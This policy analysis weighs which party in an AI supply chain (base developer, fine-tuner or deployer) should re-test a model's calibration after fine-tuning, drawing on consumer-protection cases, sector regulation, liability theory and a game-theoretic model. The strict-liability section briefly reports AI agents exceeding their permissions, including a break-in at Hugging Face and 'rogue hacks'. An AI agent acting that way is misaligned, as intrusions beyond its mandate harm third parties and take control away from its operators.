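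The compute used in later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much compute. The fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model described in the section on EU law used about one twenty-millionth of the threshold, so the law excludes nearly all third-party fine-tuners. The developers it does cover don't have to measure calibration either, since their reports deal with matters such as intended uses and restrictions.

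### When an outdated figure becomes a deceptive claim

Consumer protection law applies to almost any company that sells a product, including a fine-tuned model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. The company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim.

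Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a model and advertises that "answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time". The figure comes from a test of the original model, and the vendor's version is right 80% of the time. How the vendor words the claim makes a large difference:

| What the company publishes | Likely position |
|---|---|
| The original model's figure, presented as the product's own | Probably deceptive, since it is false and affects how customers use the product |
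| "Built on a model with an ECE of 0.02" | Risky, because a customer could reasonably think the product has the same error |
| The same figure, with a clear statement that nobody has tested the fine-tuned version | Unlikely to be deceptive |
| The base developer's own figure, tied to a named checkpoint | Still true of that checkpoint, whatever others do to copies of it |

In the first case, a vendor could be at fault even if its product turned out to be well calibrated, because it made the claim without any basis. A test of the original model is weak support for a claim about the fine-tuned one, given how much calibration changed in the fine-tuning experiments.

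Two cases come close to this. The first was in 2025, when the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been built for academic writing and was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. The dispute was about accuracy, but calibration claims can also go wrong when a figure for one kind of text is used to describe performance on another.

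The Texas attorney general brought the other case under state law, and settled it in 2024. The company, Pieces Technologies, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general considered the figure likely to be inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires Pieces to explain what any such metric means and how it was calculated if it advertises one. A similar condition on calibration claims would force a vendor to reveal which checkpoint it had tested.

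This area of law penalizes only false or unsupported claims, so a vendor that publishes no calibration figure has nothing to substantiate unless it implies one, for example by showing customers a percentage labelled "chance this answer is correct". Few vendors have a figure to repeat, since none of the nine model releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reported calibration. The threat of enforcement might discourage some vendors from publishing one.

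### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who carries the duty | What prompts a new test | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models, excluding generative AI | The bank, under non-binding guidance | First use, model changes, poor results in monitoring | The bank's own reviewers, then its supervisor |
| Generative AI at national banks | The bank, with no specific requirement to test | Possibly a material change | OCC examiners |
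| Medical devices | The manufacturer | A change listed in its plan, or one that needs a new submission | The FDA, which reviews the plan and can inspect records |
| Prediction models in hospitals | The hospital, on the researchers' proposal | First use at the hospital, then at intervals | The hospital |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers must give notice; nobody must test calibration | None | The attorney general |
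| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, but not for calibration | None for calibration | The attorney general |
| Consumer protection law | Whoever makes the claim | Making or repeating a claim about a changed product | The FTC and state attorneys general |

Several of these practices would work for fine-tuned language models with little change. Any deployer can compare the answers it accepted with the correct ones, as a bank compares predicted defaults with real ones. A vendor can write down its re-test and pass mark before fine-tuning the model, as a device manufacturer does. A contract can require Colorado's change notices and version records from vendors the law doesn't cover. Local recalibration would also work, at least for models with a usable confidence signal.

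Other features depend on the setting. A bank has a supervisor that can examine it at any time, and a large bank can afford reviewers who didn't build the model. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face has neither. Banks also get many of their labels free because borrowers eventually repay or default, whereas the insurance firm has to pay someone to judge whether a letter was right.

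The FDA's system relies on the software having a fixed purpose. The manufacturer of the radiology software knows which reports the software will read and what an urgent finding is, so it can choose test cases years in advance. The firm's claims model, with its twelve categories, could have a similar plan. A general chat model could not, because customers use it for tasks as different as letters and spreadsheets, and nobody can say beforehand which questions the test should contain.

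## Which party should bear the duty

Existing law rarely requires anyone to re-test calibration after fine-tuning, so regulators and companies drafting contracts can still choose who should do it. The arguments for each party depend mainly on five questions: who caused the change, who can measure its effect most cheaply, who benefits, who could pay for the harm, and whom a regulator can reach.

### The five tests

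The party that fine-tuned the model chose the training data and the number of epochs, and it can change them if the result is bad. Assigning the duty to the party that caused the change therefore gives it to someone able to fix the problem.

Economists often prefer to give responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, as the Cato Institute explains in an article on AI and securities law. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) bases its test on the same idea. For calibration, the cost includes labelling cases, running the model and acting on the result. The party that can label cases most cheaply may not be the one that can run the model most cheaply.

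Asking who benefits is mostly a test of whether it is fair to give a party the duty. The test is rather weak here, because all three parties usually gain something from a fine-tuned model and each can pass its costs on through prices.

Ability to pay matters because a company that can't pay for harm has less reason to prevent it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists this among four considerations for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and safety rules before it. The others are who knows more about the risk, whether injured people would sue, and what each system costs to run.

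Suppose a fine-tuned model has a 10% chance of causing $500,000 in losses, and a $5,000 re-test would cut that chance to 2%. The test is well worth running because it prevents $40,000 of expected losses. But a vendor with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the test would save it just $1,600, and it has no financial reason to test. A rich vendor might not test either. If injured customers recovered only a tenth of their losses on average, the test would save the rich vendor $4,000, which is still less than the test costs. Requiring the test in advance would avoid both problems, although a regulator might require tests that aren't worth their cost. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

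Finally, a duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) considers the feasibility of enforcement alongside least-cost avoidance.

These tests often point to different parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand their own use best but may not know about limitations found earlier in the chain, and that nobody has a complete picture of the system.

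### The case for the base developer

A base developer can study once how fine-tuning affects its model's calibration, which thousands of fine-tuners would otherwise discover separately. Before releasing the model, it could fine-tune copies on several public datasets, with different methods and numbers of epochs, and publish how much calibration changed each time.

Suppose 1,000 companies fine-tune the model, 30% of them get a badly calibrated result, and each failed run costs $5,000 to redo. If a study helped them choose better training settings and reduced the failure rate to 20%, it would save $500,000 in total. No single company would pay for such a study, because its own expected saving is only $500.

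The base developer also holds the pre-trained checkpoint, which can serve as a reference for correcting a fine-tuned model's confidence without labels. Fine-tuners can use that checkpoint only if the developer releases it.

The main objection is that the developer can't foresee each use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning, prompts and other downstream choices affect results so much that tests covering only a few of them are a poor guide to performance. The calibration experiments support this, since the same model had very different calibration errors after fine-tuning on different datasets.

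The developer's results could still help a buyer choose a model. In Huang and colleagues' multilingual experiment, the same training data damaged Gemma's calibration far more than Mistral's. A company that knew this would have good reason to try Mistral first. So a sensitivity study seems worth asking for, as long as nobody uses it in place of testing the tuned model.

If base developers were responsible for the calibration of every modified copy, they might forbid fine-tuning or stop offering it. That would also prevent fine-tunes that improve calibration, such as Xie and colleagues' supervised run.

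### The case for the fine-tuner

The fine-tuner makes the change and has the new checkpoint before anyone relies on it. If a test shows poor calibration, the fine-tuner can go back to an earlier epoch, change the data or add label smoothing. A deployer that finds the same problem later can usually only correct the confidence values, move the threshold or complain.

Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, and that fine-tuners should be responsible for what they control because fine-tuning changes what the model does and the risks it carries. Calibration is a good example, since fine-tuning can make a model's confidence misleading even when its accuracy improves.

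Some fine-tuners are also well equipped to test. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant. Lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions for it. A team like that could set aside a few hundred questions for a calibration test with little extra work.

Many fine-tuners have no team to test calibration. A student who tunes a model over a weekend can't pay experts to grade its answers, and might not upload it if this were required. The duty could reasonably depend on what the fine-tuner offers. The student could warn users by writing "nobody has tested this model's calibration since fine-tuning", which costs nothing. A vendor that sells a fine-tuned model for automatic decisions should test its calibration.

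Lack of data from real use is harder to overcome. A vendor with forty customers may test on a mixture of their cases and find that 90% of accepted answers are right, when only 75% are right for one of those customers. The vendor can't promise that every customer's cases resemble the population it tested, though it can state what that population was.

Fine-tuners may also object that they would take the blame for faults they inherited. Testing the original model on the same cases would show how much of the error was already there. The vendor would still have to report the fine-tuned model's calibration error, because a customer's losses are the same whichever training run caused the overconfidence.

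### The case for the deployer

The deployer sees the real inputs, sets the threshold and decides which answers a person checks. It may also be the only party that learns which answers were wrong. The Cato Institute makes a similar argument about securities law. It says a financial firm that uses a generic model is far better placed than the developer to manage the legal risks, partly because the firm has its own compliance team.

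Another argument comes from employment law, where an employer bears the whole share of fault that a court assigns to its employee. By analogy, a deployer would bear the share assigned to its AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses this rule as a benchmark, without fully endorsing it, in an experiment with mock jurors. One participant assigned 15% of the fault to the AI system. When that share had to be reassigned to the people and company involved, the participant gave only 7 points to the deployer, 6 to the user and 2 to the victim. One participant doesn't establish a pattern, but the example shows how a deployer could avoid part of the AI system's share if the law let juries divide it according to their sense of fairness.

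A deployer also can't necessarily avoid responsibility by telling people to check the answers themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that rejected this defence and made Google liable for its AI search summaries. However, Google both builds and deploys its models, so the case doesn't help to divide responsibility between separate companies.

However, a deployer may lack both the skill and the access needed to re-verify calibration. A ten-person law firm, for example, may never see a confidence value, let alone the original model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which companies can see little of the supply chain because they have no contracts with the parties there.

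The deployer can still grade a random sample of accepted answers without access to the model, but this catches a bad gate only after it has begun to affect customers. It also duplicates work if many deployers use the same product. If 500 small clinics each labelled 316 cases to test it, they would label 158,000 in total, although the vendor could have found a severe fault with the first 316. It makes more sense for the vendor to run a full test before the sale and for each clinic to run a smaller check on its own patients.

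### Regulate downstream, upstream or neither

Williams and colleagues set out three broad options for regulating modified models:

- **Regulate downstream.** Fine-tuners would have to register, document or test what they've changed. A regulator could act directly against a risky modification, but it would have to supervise a large and varied group, and the costs would fall hardest on small firms.
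- **Regulate upstream.** Base developers would have to anticipate modifications, for example by testing for them, restricting them or vetting customers. The regime would stay small, but many of these measures are impractical for open models, and developers might restrict harmless work.
- **Add no new regulation.** Governments would issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for harm, applies to fine-tuners. This is cheap and flexible, but it may give companies too little reason to act.

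They recommend issuing guidance now and requiring base developers to consider modifications whenever upstream regulation arrives. They would hold direct duties on fine-tuners in reserve for a small group whose changes could create unacceptable risks.

Their main concern is dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Only some of their reasoning carries over to calibration.

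| Argument | For dangerous capabilities | For calibration |
|---|---|---|
| People may remove protections on purpose | Central | Weak; a vendor may like a model that sounds sure, but most harm is probably accidental |
| Base developers can't foresee every modification | Strong | At least as strong, because calibration also depends on the questions |
| Fine-tuners lack the access to find problems | Serious, especially through an API | Weaker, because many tests need only outputs and labels |
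| Testing is too hard for small firms | Serious, because it needs scarce experts | Weaker, because a few hundred labels can test a gate |
| Rules should focus on the most capable models | Reasonable | Poor; some of the largest losses were in small models |
| Tort law acts only after harm | Serious, because a catastrophe may be irreversible | Serious for another reason: losses may be too small and scattered for anyone to sue |

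Restrictions on fine-tuning and background checks on customers make little sense for calibration, but other proposals fit almost unchanged. Williams and colleagues suggest that base developers should label versions clearly and should recommend methods for testing modified models. Both steps would make a re-test easier without making the base developer responsible for the result.

The proposed filter for regulating fine-tuners doesn't suit calibration. It would cover only changes to models that are already regulated, and only if the fine-tuner had knowingly weakened safeguards or had other reasons to suspect unacceptable risk. An insurer that tuned an 8-billion-parameter model and accidentally doubled its wrong payments would probably fall outside it. Calibration needs a lighter duty that applies to more fine-tuners.

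### How a weak rule can lower safety

A rule that binds only fine-tuners could lead base developers to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the game runs as follows:

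1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both players.
2. The players agree what share of the revenue the generalist will get, written $\delta$.
3. The generalist brings the model's safety up to $\beta_0$.
4. The specialist raises it from $\beta_0$ to $\beta_1$.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to $\beta_1$, and the players split it.

Either player can walk away, in which case both get nothing. If they stay, their profits are

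$$U_G = \delta r\beta_1 - c_0\beta_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)r\beta_1 - c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $G$ is the generalist, $D$ is the specialist, $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of the work. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

If $r = c_0 = c_1 = 1$ and the players split the revenue equally, then without a rule each player adds 0.25 to safety, because any more would cost them more than it earned. Final safety is 0.50, and each player's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

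Now the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.40 for the specialist alone, below the product's current level of 0.50. The generalist can now do nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.40. The specialist pays 0.16 for the work and receives 0.20, so it stays in the market. The generalist receives 0.20 for no work, which is more than the 0.1875 it made before. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

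The table compares other rules. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows, and the other rows follow from their formulas when the split is fixed at one half.

| Rule | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Generalist must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
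| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone also brings safety to 1.00, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. When the rule binds both players, both earn more than they would without it, because each wants the other to do more and the rule makes a promise to do so credible.

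In this example, only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 lower safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by contributing as before. A floor above 0.50 raises safety as long as both players stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful floor exists whenever both players get a share of the revenue and costs have this squared form. The effect can be small. In their worked example, which lets the players renegotiate the split, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They also found that a floor can lower safety in simulations where the players choose both safety and performance.

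### Does the backfiring result apply to calibration?

The result depends on assumptions that fit calibration only partly. One is that the generalist would invest something without the rule. Developers that publish no calibration figures may still work on calibration privately, but those that do no such work have no effort to withdraw.

In the game, the specialist also builds on the generalist's work and never destroys it. Actual fine-tuning can destroy good calibration, and a correction fitted afterwards can restore it however well calibrated the original model was. Revenue in the game also rises with safety, but buyers can't pay more for good calibration if nobody publishes calibration results.

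The proof applies to rules that set a floor, under which the generalist knows exactly how much the specialist will do. It doesn't cover a duty to measure calibration and disclose the result, because that duty sets no minimum.

This concern applies mainly to API providers, which charge for every use of a tuned model, because the possible loss of safety depends on the generalist's share of revenue. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) uses a related game in which a generalist that releases its model more openly gives up revenue because it can no longer charge directly for use. If the generalist's share in the example above were 10% instead of 50%, only floors between 0.475 and 0.50 would backfire, and safety could fall by at most 0.025, compared with almost 0.125 under the equal split.

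An article in Fast Company Middle East raises the same concern about software that summarises doctors' notes. The base model's developer chooses how to train and document it, and the medical software company handles clinical validation and human review. According to the article, regulators should consider how a requirement on one layer would affect the others. For calibration, this division of work is a good reason to give the base developer some duty of its own, but it is weak evidence that a duty on fine-tuners alone would make matters worse.

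### Would strict liability be better?

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for injuries the tiger causes, regardless of precautions.

The idea gained support in 2026 after incidents with AI agents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that American courts could treat advanced AI like other activities whose risks nobody can fully remove. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Law360) reports a bipartisan push to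 hold both makers and users liable. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) covers renewed calls for liability rules after the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. These proposals respond mainly to dangerous agents, not to misleading confidence scores.

One advantage of strict liability for calibration is that a regulator wouldn't need to specify how many cases to label or which metric to use. A company that had to pay for its gate's mistakes could decide for itself how much testing was worthwhile.

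The harm is hard to define. A perfectly calibrated model still gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong when it is 90% confident. If the company must pay for every wrong answer, good calibration is no defence. If it must pay only for errors due to miscalibration, someone has to identify them. Suppose a gate makes 200 errors where customers were told to expect 100. Any given error has a 50% chance of being one of the extra ones. A court that required each customer to show that miscalibration "more likely than not" caused the loss would reject every claim, but with a few more errors it would accept them all.

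Holding base developers strictly liable would make them pay for harm caused by thresholds they never saw. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, discourage open-source releases, or push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that sold finished claims software directly to insurers would at least have the model, the training data and the threshold, but insurers would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

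*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) would limit developers' strict liability to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A badly calibrated claims gate falls well outside that set. For ordinary commercial uses, it seems more promising to require a test and let courts treat failure to run it as evidence of carelessness.

### What should trigger the duty?

A rule could apply only to fine-tunes that use more than a certain amount of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a trigger should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not apply to too many people. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but a fine-tuner can stop just below the limit, and small runs can still change a model's behaviour. A limit on the number of training examples has the same faults. No experiment has yet found a fine-tuning size below which calibration is safe.

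A trigger could instead depend on how much the model changed. This tracks the risk better, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the duty to test applies. They could start with the smaller check on unlabelled cases described earlier. But a small difference is less reassuring after fine-tuning, because the sample may be missing the questions where the difference matters.

The most sensible basis for the duty is how the tuned model's confidence values are used. The duty would apply when somebody shows a confidence value to people who rely on it, or when software acts on one. A company that uses a tuned model to draft advertising slogans, and has a person choose among them, would have nothing to test, because calibration does not affect what happens to the slogans and there is no agreed way to mark a slogan right or wrong.

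The view that no duty is needed where confidence is neither shown nor used is persuasive if "used" is read broadly. Software can act on confidence without displaying it. Xie and colleagues' system searched for documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold, and a similar rule could decide when an agent asks a person for help. A model can also show confidence in words, as when it tells a customer "you are definitely covered", although such language is harder to test than numbers.

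A customer may also change how a model is used. For example, a vendor may sell a model that displays no confidence, and the customer may later build a gate based on how often its repeated answers agree. The customer should then have to test that gate, since the vendor couldn't have known about it. The vendor should still say whether it has tested the model's calibration, so that the customer doesn't assume an old figure applies.

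### Designs for a shared duty

If several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them encourages that party to do too little, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But a duty that everyone shares equally can leave each party waiting for the others. A workable design must assign separate tasks and specify who is responsible if a task isn't done.

Rules in other industries suggest ways to divide the work. As Williams and colleagues describe, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe, even if another company built the aircraft. A similar rule for fine-tuning would make the fine-tuner test the complete tuned model. EU food law requires each business to know whom it bought from and whom it sold to. An equivalent rule for AI would let a deployer trace a bad model back to the fine-tune that caused the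 problem, without requiring anyone to know the entire chain.

The tasks could follow what each party can do:

| Party | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Publish calibration for the released checkpoint, a test method and a sensitivity study | Keep the original available long enough for comparison, and announce changes |
| Fine-tuner | Test the tuned model on the advertised use, and pass on the results and the parent's name | Test again after each new tuning run |
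| Deployer | Check the gate on its own cases | Grade a regular sample, and report failures to the fine-tuner |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls one layer of a system should be liable for failures in that layer. Naming another company as the system's owner in a contract wouldn't by itself shift that liability. This would prevent a host from making customers responsible for an update they couldn't see or stop. The parties could still decide by contract who does the work and who pays for it.

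Dividing the cost of a failure is harder. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) draws on the US Superfund system for cleaning up polluted land. In the paper's account, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise.

In the earlier worked example, the claims model was right 88% of the time at 90% confidence before fine-tuning and 80% of the time after. Out of 1,000 claims accepted at that confidence, customers would expect 100 errors and get 200. The original model's miscalibration would account for 20 of the extra errors and the fine-tuning for 80. A fine-tuner with test results for both models could ask the base developer to bear a fifth of the cost of the extra errors, at least if the developer had claimed good calibration on such cases. A fine-tuner that never tested the original would bear the whole cost, which gives it a reason to run the comparison.

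The division would be inexact. The original model's result came from only 200 accepted claims and was consistent with perfect calibration, so the 20 errors might be due to chance. The tuned model also accepted many claims that the original would have sent to staff. For small losses, arguing over each party's share could cost more than the losses. It would be simpler for the customer to claim against the vendor, which could then seek to recover money from others under its contracts.

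### An open-weight chain with a foreign developer

Suppose a small European vendor downloads Alibaba's Qwen3, fine-tunes it to sort insurance claims, and sells the software to an insurance firm. Alibaba has no contract with the firm and may not know the product exists.

The vendor caused the change and holds both checkpoints, so it can test most cheaply if the insurer supplies recent labelled claims. The insurer is more likely to be able to pay for serious losses. A local regulator can reach both the vendor and the insurer, but may not be able to reach Alibaba. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) notes that a state can obtain some compliance by enforcing its laws against local deployers.

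The vendor should therefore test before the sale, and the insurer should not switch on the gate until it has seen the result and checked a sample of its own claims. A rule that depended on Alibaba would leave the insurer unprotected if Alibaba ignored it. Buyers may still influence the developer indirectly, because if insurers demand test results, vendors will prefer base models with published calibration figures and stable version names.

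If an anonymous volunteer had tuned the model, nobody could enforce a duty against them, so the vendor that built the model into a product would have to take over the fine-tuner's tasks. If the insurer had downloaded the model directly, those tasks would fall to the insurer. Either firm would have chosen a model of unknown quality and could choose another, which justifies the duty even though it may seem harsh on a firm that changed nothing. The rule would also stop companies from avoiding a test by picking models whose makers nobody can find.

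There is little risk that a duty on the vendor would backfire in this chain. Alibaba earns little or nothing from the insurer's use of Qwen3, so the duty would hardly change what Alibaba spends on calibration.

### An API chain

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a closed model on the developer's servers and sells it to law firms as a research assistant. The assistant gives the probability, as a percentage, that a cited case supports the lawyer's argument.

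Here the cause is partly shared. The software company chose the examples, but the developer wrote the training software and may have fixed some of its settings. The developer can run both models most cheaply, while the software company has lawyers who can judge the answers. Qian and colleagues describe how providers charge for fine-tuning, usually by the amount of data, and again whenever customers use the tuned model. The developer therefore earns money even from a badly calibrated fine-tune. It also has ample money and a contract with every fine-tuner, so a regulator could reach thousands of modified models through one company.

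These facts justify a larger role for the developer than in the open-weight chain. The developer should return token probabilities for tuned models, offer a tool that compares each tuned model with the original on the customer's labelled examples, and give notice before it changes or retires either version. The software company should supply the labels, run the test and publish the result for the percentage that lawyers see. The law firms should check a sample of citations from their own fields, because a model well calibrated on contract disputes may be overconfident about tax.

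The software company might resist publishing calibration figures. In Qian and colleagues' economic model, policies that make downstream firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers and raise the developer's profits, but they reduce the downstream firms' profits. Publishing comparable calibration figures for legal assistants would probably have a similar effect, though the economic model doesn't include calibration. Because the developer would probably profit, it is reasonable to ask it to pay for the testing tool.

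Placing the duty only on the software company would be riskier here than in the Qwen3 chain, because the developer shares the revenue and could leave more of the work to the software company. The developer could also make the software company's test impossible by withdrawing the original model or withholding probabilities. The developer's tasks should therefore be enforceable, though the software company remains responsible for the percentage it shows to lawyers.
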